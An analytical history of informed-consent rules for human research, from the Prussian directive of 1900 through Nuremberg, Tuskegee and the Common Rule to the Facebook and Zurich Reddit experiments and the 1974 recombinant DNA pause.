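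On the day of the judgment, the Prussian minister responsible for medicine sent a directive to the heads of hospitals and clinics. It prohibited procedures done purely for science unless the patient was a legally competent adult who had clearly agreed after hearing about the possible harmful effects. Only the head of the clinic could perform or authorise such a procedure, and the patient's file had to show that the doctor had met these conditions.

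The directive left the existing rules on procedures for diagnosis, treatment or immunisation unchanged, which was a large exemption. Neisser could have argued that his experiment counted as immunisation, because he had been testing whether a serum protected people against syphilis. Moll and Krischel cite two later scandals as evidence that the directive failed. Paul Ehrlich had a new syphilis drug tried on several hundred patients without their consent, and in 1912 Friedrich Franz Friedmann had 53 orphans vaccinated without asking their guardians. But Ehrlich was testing a treatment and Friedmann a vaccine, so these cases are better evidence that the directive covered too little than that doctors disobeyed it.

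Enforcement was also weak. The commission meant to check published research for breaches stopped work in 1913, after considering only six cases and judging them all harmless. Albert Moll, a Berlin neurologist, described more than 600 questionable experiments in a 1902 book on medical ethics. One researcher had experimented on 14 orphans and explained that perhaps he should have started with animals, but suitable calves cost too much. Most of these experiments probably predated the directive, but they show how much a diligent monitor might have found. Moll complained that the ministry had left enforcement to the professors who ran the clinics, and that some of them were among the worst offenders. Other German states do not seem to have adopted the directive.

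### The Reich guidelines of 1931

Criticism of medical experiments grew again in the 1920s, when the drug industry was testing new products widely on German hospital patients. In March 1930 the Reich Health Council met to discuss when doctors could experiment on people. One of the two main speakers, Friedrich Müller, rejected a proposal from Berlin's medical chamber for an official body to oversee experiments, because he thought it would stifle research and make German medicine less competitive internationally. The other, Alfons Stauder, concluded that doctors would have to set the limits according to their own conscience.

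While the council was meeting, doctors in Lübeck were giving newborn babies a tuberculosis vaccine by mouth. Live tuberculosis bacteria had contaminated it in the laboratory, and nobody had done the animal tests that could have revealed the contamination. Of the 251 babies who received it, 72 died of tuberculosis and another 135 fell ill but recovered, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. Other accounts put the deaths at 75 or 77. Albert Calmette, one of the vaccine's developers, had presented it as an established treatment rather than an experiment, so nobody had to warn the parents about its risks.

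Julius Moses, a doctor and Social Democratic member of parliament, publicised the deaths and drafted rules to prevent similar disasters. The Interior Ministry issued national guidelines on 28 February 1931. They covered new treatments as well as purely scientific experiments, which closed the biggest gap in the Prussian directive. Doctors had to give patients relevant information and get their consent for both, but could start an urgent treatment if they could not get consent in time. They also had to keep a written record and could not exploit a patient's poverty. The guidelines prohibited experiments on dying patients and allowed experiments on minors only if the risk was minimal. Many commentators consider these rules stricter than the international codes that followed the Second World War, except that they did not require independent review.

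The guidelines were not a statute. Dingwall and Rozelle think they worked more like a clause in a contract, since doctors had to sign a commitment to them when they took a job in an institution under the council's authority. An employer would presumably have disciplined a doctor who broke them. A plan to turn the guidelines into law ended when the Nazis came to power, according to the historian Miriam Offer in *Medical Ethics in the 70 Years after the Nuremberg Code* (2018), a collection edited by Czech, Druml and Weindling.

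### Why the guidelines did not stop the Nazi experiments

Germany had not repealed its 1931 guidelines requiring consent to medical experiments when, during the war, German doctors put prisoners at Dachau in freezing water and forced others to drink seawater. At Auschwitz, they sterilised people with X-rays.

Dingwall and Rozelle argue that both sets of German rules failed because most doctors had never accepted them. Many doctors came out of the First World War believing that the nation's welfare mattered more than the individual patient's, and during the 1920s more began to describe disabled and incurable people as a burden. Even *Ethik*, a journal that doctors had founded in 1922 to discuss medical ethics, later published arguments for sterilisation and euthanasia. Moses warned in 1932 that the Nazis would turn the doctor into an executioner, and he died in the Theresienstadt camp ten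 years later. Dingwall and Rozelle admit that historians have not yet worked out in detail how these attitudes affected the rules.

After the war, representatives of the German medical profession claimed that politicians had forced Nazi ideology on an otherwise sound profession, and that only a few fanatical doctors had taken part. The historian Volker Roelcke points out in the same collection that this account conflicted with evidence already available in the late 1940s. The German Medical Assembly formally acknowledged doctors' responsibility only in 2012.

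Dingwall and Rozelle's view that there was not much of a norm for the regime to overpower seems more likely than the profession's account, in which doctors sincerely held one. On either account the break was political, since doctors needed no new technique to experiment on prisoners without asking them. The state stopped protecting patients, supplied the prisoners and shielded the doctors who used them. The episode is therefore evidence of what happens when enforcement disappears, but provides little evidence about technical change.

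### Whether the guidelines remained in force

Historians disagree about the legal status of the guidelines under the Nazis. Hans-Martin Sass describes them as binding law until 1945. Norman Howard-Jones once took a similar view, but later called them recommendations without legal force. Moll and Krischel consider them formally valid until 1945. Roelcke thinks they lasted until the early 1960s as an official standard for applying existing law, rather than as legal rules themselves.

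This dispute is partly about what "in force" means, since a rule can remain official without being a law. The best evidence that the guidelines outlasted the Nazis is in letters that Roelcke found. In May 1949 Heinrich Hörlein, who had directed drug research at the chemical company IG Farben, wrote to Paul Martini, Germany's leading authority on clinical trials. An American court at Nuremberg had recently acquitted Hörlein of involvement in concentration camp experiments, and he thought it fortunate that the judges had not known about the guidelines. He wanted the consent requirement removed because it put doctors who tested new drugs at risk. Martini agreed that it was a trap, but advised waiting because the public was still too sensitive after the Nazi years. Their concern suggests that both men thought the guidelines still applied.

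Their complaint involved a new method. Martini's textbook recommended blind trials, in which patients do not know what they are receiving, so that their expectations cannot affect the result. Hörlein and Martini took this to mean that patients should not know about the trial at all, which conflicted with the guidelines. They treated the new method as a reason to weaken consent, but they could have adapted it to fit the guidelines, because a patient can agree to join a trial without knowing which drug she will get. In a survey in the mid-1950s, most professors of paediatrics also called the guidelines a hindrance to research.

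### The Nuremberg Code

Between late 1946 and August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them doctors, for crimes that included the camp experiments. The defendants pointed out that other countries had carried out dangerous research on prisoners. The argument was awkward for the prosecution, which could not find clear written rules in any country except Germany.

Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist who advised the prosecution at the Nuremberg doctors' trial, presented draft rules at a meeting in Paris in the summer of 1946. That December, the American Medical Association approved a shorter version that required voluntary consent, prior tests on animals, and proper medical protection and management. According to *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy*, the United States had no written guidelines before this. American doctors therefore first wrote down their rules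 on human experiments largely to judge the experiments of German doctors.

The judges combined Ivy's draft with another by Leo Alexander, a doctor working with the prosecution, and included ten principles in their verdict. The first, which Shuster (1997) reprints, begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The person must be legally able to consent, free from force or deceit, and well enough informed to make a sensible decision. Another principle lets the subject leave the experiment at any time. Most of the rest concern the subject's welfare, for example by requiring the risk to be in proportion to the likely benefit. The historian Paul Weindling notes, in the collection by Czech and colleagues, that the judges did not use the phrase "informed consent", and that people began calling the principles the Nuremberg Code only around 1963.

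Many American researchers thought the Code did not apply to them. In the same collection, Arianne Lachapelle-Henry, Priyanka Jethwani and Michael Grodin give several reasons. The Code came from a murder trial, so doctors saw it as a rule for Nazis and considered it too legalistic for ordinary medicine. They were used to deciding what was best for their patients, and some feared it would slow medical progress. They also believed it applied only to healthy volunteers. A doctor testing a drug on sick people could regard the test as part of their care and not ask for consent to research. Calmette had used much the same distinction to avoid warning parents in Lübeck.

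The judges probably did not intend such a narrow reading. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* argues from the text of the judgment that they meant the Code to apply to human experiments everywhere. Some American officials took the Code seriously. In 1953 a Pentagon council recommended adopting all its principles for national security research, and the NIH's guidelines of the mid-1950s called it the ten commandments of medical research on people. But in 1953 the CIA also began giving LSD and other drugs to people without their knowledge.

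### Henry Beecher's list

Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthetics at Harvard, also disliked the Code and called it a "rigid set of legalistic demands". He preferred the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and has since revised many times. But he thought American researchers were treating patients badly, and he admitted that earlier work in his own laboratory was open to criticism.

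Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, describe how Henry Beecher tried to draw attention to unethical research. His long scholarly article in 1959 was little noticed. In 1965 he described 18 unethical studies to a group of journalists in Michigan and told them that ethical breaches were "almost, one fears, universal". Several major newspapers reported the speech. Some colleagues were furious that he had gone to the press and accused him of presenting exceptions as common practice. He added 32 examples and sent the paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which rejected it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a version with 22 examples in June 1966.

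In one of the studies, researchers withheld treatment from soldiers with rheumatic fever, and in another they took extensive experimental X-rays of newborns. Beecher had found the studies in the published work of leading medical schools, hospitals and companies. Proto (2011) reports that the historian David Rothman later wrote that Beecher's most controversial conclusion was that such practices "represented the mainstream of science".

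Beecher chose his 22 examples because they were bad, so they cannot show how common such research was. He also noted that only two of his original 50 papers mentioned consent, but doctors might have obtained consent without reporting it. A better indication is his check of 100 consecutive studies published in one journal in 1964, 12 of which he judged unethical. That is far from "almost universal", but it is high for a profession that thought it did not need the Code. The figure is also rough, because it rests on one man's judgement of one journal.

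In 1963 doctors injected live cancer cells into 22 patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. They said they had obtained oral consent, but had not told the patients that the cells were cancerous because this might have upset them. The authorities found the doctors guilty of fraud, deceit and unprofessional conduct. The doctors replied that they had followed the customs of the time, under which researchers often did not document consent. If so, those customs had moved far from the American Medical Association's own 1946 rule.

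Beecher left out the names of the researchers because he did not want them prosecuted. He also doubted that patients could ever give fully informed consent. He trusted a conscientious investigator more than formal rules or ethics committees, both of which the American government eventually relied on.

### Penicillin and the Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in 400 black men in Macon County, Alabama. The researchers planned to record how the disease developed over six months but continued for 40 years. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* describes the men as impoverished sharecroppers who did not know that they had syphilis or that anyone was studying them. Most of those who attended the clinic thought they were getting treatment for "bad blood".

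The men had therefore not given informed consent even at the start, and no later invention can explain that. But the researchers also had a duty to protect their patients from avoidable harm, and here technology made a difference.

In 1932, treatments for syphilis were toxic and did not work well, so a researcher could claim that the men in the Tuskegee study lost little by going without them. The claim was doubtful, especially since nobody had let the men decide, but it gave the study a rationale that depended on the state of medicine. In 1943 John Mahoney and colleagues at the Public Health Service, which also ran the study, first cured syphilis patients with penicillin. The drug became available in the late 1940s and was the standard treatment by the 1950s. The rationale no longer held, because every further year of observation deprived the men of a cure.

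The researchers did not offer the men penicillin or tell them about it, and continued to watch the disease progress. They maintained that they were only observing. Before 1943 this was at least arguable, although they were already deceiving the men. Once doctors could prescribe penicillin, the study could continue only if the men did not get a drug that other patients were receiving, so the researchers were intervening by keeping them untreated. About 29 of the study's 40 years came after the discovery that penicillin worked.

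Anaesthesia had benefited both physiologists and the animals they experimented on, but giving penicillin to the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study would have helped the men and ended the study. Penicillin also made untreated syphilis rarer, so the men would have been hard to replace. A new technique can make a norm much easier to follow without changing what researchers do, if following the norm would mean losing their results.

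The Tuskegee researchers must have had access to the relevant standards. The NIH, which is part of the Public Health Service, cited the Nuremberg Code as a central principle in its 1961 handbook. In February 1966 the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked hospitals and universities to set up review boards for research on people, but the Tuskegee study ran for another six years.

### The National Research Act and the Belmont Report

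The journalist Jean Heller revealed the study to the public on 25 July 1972, and it ended that year. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required a local committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), to approve federally funded research on human subjects before it began. Researchers doing such work could no longer decide on their own whether their experiments were acceptable. As Aidinoff and Kaiser describe, the board's members had to have a range of expertise, and at least one had to represent non-scientific concerns.

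The Surgeon General's request of 1966 had already led institutions towards local review, and the Act gave the practice a basis in statute. The Act also created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. According to Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *historical background*, the commission met monthly for nearly four years and held an intensive four-day session in 1976.

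The commission's *Belmont Report* appeared in 1979 and set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who cannot. Beneficence means avoiding unnecessary harm and weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice means choosing subjects fairly, so that poor or powerless people do not bear the risks of research that mainly helps others. The report linked each principle to requirements for researchers, and informed consent was the main requirement under respect for persons.

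The new system covered only research that the federal government funded, and the Food and Drug Administration had separate rules for studies of products it regulated. A private study that fell under neither set of rules could still go ahead without a review board's approval.

### Whether scandals and funding did more than codes

The order in which the rules appeared gives some support to the view that codes made very little difference, and that researchers changed their behaviour only when a scandal embarrassed them or a funder threatened to withhold money.

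| Rule | Scandals that preceded it | Who had to enforce it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian directive, 1900 | Neisser's injections | Heads of clinics | Discipline as a public employee |
| Reich guidelines, 1931 | Drug tests in hospitals; the Lübeck deaths | Hospitals, as employers | Probably discipline at work |
| Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Nazi experiments | Nobody, once the trial had ended | None specified |
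| National Research Act, 1974 | Tuskegee and other abuses | Review boards and federal funders | Loss of approval or funding |

All four rules followed a scandal, so scandal alone cannot explain why the Act, the last of them, had more effect. Unlike the earlier rules, the Act required someone other than the researcher to approve a study in advance, and it gave the researcher's institution a financial reason to make sure this happened. Its funding conditions also applied to newcomers who wanted a federal grant, even if they had never read a code.

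The role of scandals in the 1960s is harder to establish. *Trends in the Use of Common Words and Patient-Centric Language* credits Beecher's article with a wave of new rules, but the Surgeon General asked for review boards four months before the article appeared. Beecher's 1965 speech and the newspaper stories about it might have contributed. The major federal reforms came only after the Tuskegee study was exposed.

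The evidence that the rules changed is much stronger than the evidence that researchers' conduct did. Thousands of studies went through review after 1974, but a signed consent form does not show that the patient understood it. Abuses also continued. In the 1990s researchers at the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore studied cheaper ways of reducing lead paint in homes, and were accused of exposing poor black children to lead. In 2001 a Maryland court compared the study with Tuskegee. One case cannot show how common such research was. The best test would be to repeat Beecher's check of 100 consecutive papers, using papers from later years. The historian Barbara Elkeles, whom Dingwall and Rozelle cite, thinks that ethical standards improved less because of regulation than because doctors stopped assuming that science mattered more than the patient.

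Defenders of the codes can reply that people need a standard to recognise a scandal. Without one, Tuskegee might have looked like an ordinary study that had gone on too long. The Nuremberg Code sometimes served as that standard, though courts have rarely used it. In 1973 a Michigan court quoted all of it when ruling that a man confined to a mental hospital could not validly consent to experimental brain surgery. But Lachapelle-Henry, Jethwani and Grodin found no American criminal case that cited the Code, and no civil case citing it in which an injured subject won damages.

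People could also condemn these experiments without a research code, which weakens the reply. The court punished Neisser before the Prussian directive could have applied to him, and lawyers already regarded treatment without consent as assault. Anyone could see that doctors had deceived the men at Tuskegee. The codes probably mattered more for the content of later rules. When Congress finally acted, it could draw on versions of the informed-consent requirement that doctors and judges had been writing since 1900.

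The Nuremberg Code required consent in every experiment and made the researcher personally responsible for obtaining it. The U.S. federal rules, which many agencies adopted in a common form in 1991, gave much of that responsibility to institutions and allowed review boards to waive consent in some circumstances.

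## Consent rules after research moved to data and online platforms

The American rules of 1991, known as the Common Rule, are based on the principles of the *Belmont Report*. But they apply only to research on a "human subject", and a scientist can study the medical records of a million people without any of them meeting the rules' definition of that term.

### Who counts as a human subject

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the rule governs research on human subjects that federal agencies support. Someone is a human subject if the researcher gets information or tissue by interacting with them, or uses private information or tissue that identifies them.

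| Study | Federal money | Interaction | Identifiable information | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university team interviews 50 patients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The team studies 50,000 medical records with names | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless the study is exempt |
| The team studies the same records without names or other identifiers | Yes | No | No | No |
| A company tests two designs of its website on its customers | No | Yes | Yes | No |

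Even a study with human subjects may not need their consent. The rule exempts several kinds of research, including much research on existing records. A review board can also waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver.

Under the Common Rule, information counts as identifiable if the researcher could "readily" find out whose it is. Jwa, Norgaard and Poldrack (2025) point out in *Can I have your data?* that the rule does not define "readily". Under federal guidance, records that replace names with codes are non-identifiable if the key has been destroyed or an agreement keeps it from the researcher. A hospital can therefore hold a list linking every record to a patient, while a researcher who uses the records but cannot see the list is not considered to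 be studying human subjects. According to Jwa and colleagues, the researcher can even use the records for a purpose that the original consent form ruled out without breaking the Common Rule, although the original investigator still has an ethical duty to keep the promise made to participants.

### How research changed between 1991 and 2017

The Common Rule stayed virtually unchanged from 1991 to 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service, health researchers came to rely more on large databases and less on meeting patients during those years. Tissue banks also began storing samples for studies not yet planned. When the government revised the rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) said that the new volume of data, the ease of sharing it and the ways of using it to identify people had been "simply not possible, or even imaginable"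 in 1991.

Removing names protects people much less once a researcher can compare one database with another. Suppose a file gives each patient's sex, date of birth and district, and the district has 20,000 residents. Birth dates spanning 80 years give about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date, so roughly seven in ten residents have a combination that nobody else in the district shares. Anyone with a list of residents' names, sexes and birth dates could identify most of the patients in the file. If the file gives only the year of birth, about 125 residents share each combination. But if it also mentions a disease that affects one person in a thousand, a patient who has it is probably the only one among those 125, and a post on social media may reveal who that is.

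The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, the law on medical privacy, requires more than the removal of 18 listed identifiers, such as names and full dates of birth, before records can be shared freely. There must also be no reasonable basis to believe that anyone could use the remaining information to identify a person. Many people believe that removing the identifiers is enough. The MRCT Center's *Is It Time to Retire the Concept of Deidentification?* (2025), which summarises a December 2024 meeting of bioethics specialists, calls this a misreading. Much of what passes for de-identification fails the second condition.

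DNA is especially hard to make anonymous. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences cites a *New York Times* report that researchers could identify about 60% of Americans of Northern European descent through family-history databases, even if they had never joined one. Yet under the Common Rule, a genome sequence without a name or address attached does not count as readily identifiable.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, coded records generally remain personal data, so research on them must meet the regulation's requirements. The American definition therefore reflects a choice about how much research to regulate, and new techniques did not force the US government to keep it.

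### The 2017 revision

In 2015 the government proposed requiring consent for research on human tissue even if nobody could readily tell whose it was. *Our Theater of Anonymity* (Meeder and Doerr, 2025) describes this as a response to publicity about past misuse of tissue. The best-known case involved Henrietta Lacks, whose cells were used to create a very profitable cell line without her knowledge or consent.

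The proposal did not cover data, so researchers would have needed consent to study a tube of anonymous blood, but not to study an existing file containing the DNA sequence from the same blood. Jerry Menikoff, who then ran the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), described the risks of data-intensive research as informational rather than physical.

Researchers objected to the proposal to require consent for more tissue research, partly because it would have made existing tissue banks unusable, and the government dropped it. The final rule also left out a stricter test for waiving consent to tissue research, which would have made waivers very rare. Congress had prohibited waivers of consent for federally funded research on the dried blood spots that hospitals collect from newborns, but only until a revised Common Rule took effect. The final rule therefore ended that protection,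 as COGR's *Summary of Changes to the Common Rule* explains. Overall, the revision reduced the amount of tissue research that requires consent.

The government did add an option called broad consent, which lets people agree in advance to studies that nobody has designed yet. Researchers must describe in general terms what kinds of research might follow, what information or tissue they might use, and who might use it. Previously, if the original consent form did not cover a new study, researchers had to find the subjects again to ask for consent, get a waiver, or remove the identifiers. They can still remove the identifiers without asking anyone, so they have little reason to seek broad consent unless they need to know who the subjects are. Meeder and Doerr doubt that agreeing indefinitely to unspecified uses does much to support a person's autonomy.

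The revision also widened the exemptions. One had covered only clinical records and tissue that existed when a study began, and it now also covers those that doctors collect later. Exempt research has no consent requirement. Some studies that use identifiable health information are exempt because HIPAA already regulates them, but HIPAA normally requires the patient's authorisation unless a board waives it. Studies under broad consent need only a "limited" review of matters such as privacy. Molly Klote, who directed OHRP for six months until the government dismissed her in July 2025, told Defino that she suspected limited review did not work but had no data to test this (*Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, 2025).

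Researchers must now give people more information when asking for their consent, but they can also do more studies without asking for it. The consent form must state whether researchers may reuse a participant's information or tissue after removing identifiers and, where relevant, whether anyone may profit from it or sequence the participant's whole genome.

### The duty to re-examine "identifiable"

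The revised rule requires federal agencies to reconsider what "identifiable" means as technology changes. Under the wording reproduced in UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, agencies must consult experts, including experts in re-identification, within one year and then at least every four years. The government expected whole-genome sequencing to be among the first techniques it examined. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the revised rule took effect in July 2018. Counting from then, the first re-examination was due by July 2019 and the second by July 2023 at the latest.

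The agencies do not appear to have completed either. In October 2022 the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the health secretary, called the re-examination overdue in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the duty but reported no re-examination. Officials may have discussed the definition privately, but there is no sign of a published result.

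The people most likely to press for a re-examination are mostly gone. HHS terminated the advisory committee in March 2025. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that cuts that spring left OHRP with about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. The unfinished projects that Klote described to Defino did not include the re-examination.

HHS is planning another revision, which APLU's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) lists at the proposed-rule stage. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article strongly opposed to the plan, quotes the administration's view that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". Critics of the definition of "identifiable" make a similar criticism, but HHS wants to widen the exemptions for some low-risk research. The department acknowledges that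 some studies would get less oversight, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan. HHS had not published the text of the new exemptions by October 2026, so it was not yet clear which studies they would cover.

There are serious arguments for keeping the current definition. Participants in the MRCT Center meeting worried that a stricter one would discourage valuable research, because asking thousands of people for consent again takes time and money. The danger of re-identification also varies, since exposing someone's eczema usually does less harm than exposing a psychiatric illness. And some people with rare diseases would rather share their data openly than wait longer for a treatment. Meeder and Doerr conclude that review boards should stop relying on promises of anonymity and ask the affected communities which risks they would accept. Under that approach,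 a person who disagreed with the rest of the community might still have no way to refuse.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The Common Rule's limits matter most when a company experiments on its own users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread through social networks. A Facebook researcher and two academics reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014).

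Software classified friends' posts as positive or negative according to the words in them, then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers measured how many positive and negative words users wrote in their own posts.

For every thousand words they wrote, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, at a similar scale. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, so small that the researchers could detect it only because they had so many subjects. They argued that even tiny effects could matter across a network of Facebook's size.

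The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. This is a very weak form of consent, because nobody told the users about the experiment or gave them a chance to decline it. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, said its review board had not needed to review the study. The board had concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on human subjects, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and he had seen only the results, without any data that identified individuals.

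Facebook funded the experiment itself, so the Common Rule did not apply to it. If a federally funded laboratory at Cornell had altered the feeds, a review board would have had to consider the experiment. Because Facebook altered them instead, the experiment fell outside the rule, even though a university scientist helped design the study and co-authored the paper.

After public protests, the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an "editorial expression of concern" in July 2014 but did not retract the paper. The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule. The editors accepted that Facebook had no obligation to do so, but were concerned that its methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. They thus applied the norm to a company that the regulation did not cover. Facebook announced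 a stricter internal review process that October.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Ten years later, language models let a small academic team run a covert experiment on a platform it did not own. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

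*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' summary, says they assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models were given only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers trained a model on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies, an AI judge chose the best one, and a researcher checked it for harmful content before it was posted.

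Some of these comments included invented life stories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the personas included a male survivor of statutory rape, a black man who criticised Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Readers could not know that these people did not exist, and might have given the comments extra weight because they seemed to come from experience.

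The most often quoted totals are 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. The researchers reported much higher success rates because they calculated them differently.

| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. Even if all 478 had received the most successful type of reply, its 18% success rate would have produced only 86 deltas. The total of 137 must therefore include deltas from outside the analysed sample, and the 1,783 comments probably include follow-up replies in the same discussions. Excluding deleted posts could also have inflated the success rates, if people who delete their posts are less likely to award a delta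 and the human baseline did not exclude deleted posts in the same way.

The results also weaken the case for profiling people without their knowledge. Personalised replies did only about one percentage point better than generic ones, and their confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Their summary says that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university later said that the committee had called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far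 as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the committee.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication, saying the project had yielded important insights and its risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit suspended the accounts used in the experiment and said it was making formal legal demands against the researchers. Within days the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish the results, and that its ethics committee would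 review such studies more strictly and consult online communities first.

American rules might not have prevented the Zurich experiment. The researchers interacted with people, so a federally funded American team would normally have needed a board's approval. But a board can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver, and the Zurich team and its university argued that the experiment met both conditions. The outcome would have depended on whether the board agreed that deceiving people about rape and racism posed minimal risk.

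### Whether the consent norm is eroding

People who think consent is eroding can point to how much research no longer requires it. Most studies of anonymous records fall outside the Common Rule, and the 2017 revision exempted more studies of identifiable records. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports concerns that AI's ability to connect separate databases could leave review boards unable to tell whether a study involves human subjects.

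The protests over the Facebook and Zurich experiments suggest that the consent norm survives. People still called both experiments breaches, which is part of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test of a stable norm. The journal's editors objected to Facebook's conduct even though it was lawful, and the Zurich team decided not to publish its results.

The British public reacted similarly when the government arranged to collect identifiable patient records from family doctors under a 2012 law. Patients could opt out, and a committee was to vet requests for the data. People still objected so strongly that the scheme ended in 2016, according to the MRCT Center.

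People can object only to experiments they hear about. The Zurich researchers reported that no forum user raised the concern that AI had written the experiment's comments. The public learned of that experiment because the researchers disclosed it, and of Facebook's because the company published a paper. A political campaign or an advertiser running the same test would have no reason to disclose it or publish the results. Public anger therefore mostly restrains people who intend to publish. They are a smaller share of those able to run such experiments now that a language model can write the comments.

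The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, but that the Zurich team had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of just observing data. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's tests of how persuasive its models were, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Members had presumably not consented to those tests either. The moderators' reaction is good evidence of a norm against secretly experimenting on people, but much weaker evidence of a norm against studying their data without asking.

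The medical profession's official wording on data has become more demanding. The World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki in October 2024. SRAI's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026) notes that the declaration now requires registration of all research involving human subjects. The declaration also calls for consent to the collection, storage and foreseeable reuse of data that are identifiable or "re-identifiable". Where consent is impossible or impracticable, an ethics committee must approve the reuse. This standard covers many records that American researchers can use without consent or review, but it applies only to medical research and the association cannot enforce it.

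The gap between the rules' wording and what they cover could grow as developers train AI systems on personal records. The Congressional Research Service suggests that policymakers consider whether the Common Rule adequately protects people when researchers use their identifiable information to develop AI, and whether the rule should apply to this work. Applying it might not lead to many more requests for consent. SACHRP thought that even AI studies under a board's active oversight would very likely qualify for a consent waiver, because researchers could not practicably contact everyone in such large datasets.

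## The recombinant DNA guidelines, 1974 to 2026

The main rules on consent to medical research all followed scandals, but American molecular biologists restricted their own recombinant DNA research in 1974, before anyone had reported any harm from it. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their restrictions into guidelines. The guidelines are still in force, although in 1981 NIH exempted about four-fifths of the research they covered.

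Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. To copy a frog gene in bacteria, for example, a scientist uses an enzyme to cut the gene out of frog DNA and to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own chromosome. Some enzymes leave short matching ends on the pieces, which makes them easy to join. The scientist joins the pieces and puts the combined ring into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which copies the frog gene every time it divides. If the bacterium can also read an added gene, it makes the protein the gene encodes. Companies later used this method to make human insulin.

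### The pause of 1974

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put DNA from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how her instructor, Robert Pollack, immediately objected. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that a strain carrying tumour genes could make people ill. Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, could not be certain that his staff would be safe, so he postponed the experiment.

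Berg's decision restrained only his own laboratory. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and their colleagues had put a plasmid with genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, where the genes worked. They soon copied frog DNA in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers of such experiments, and the Academy turned to Berg.

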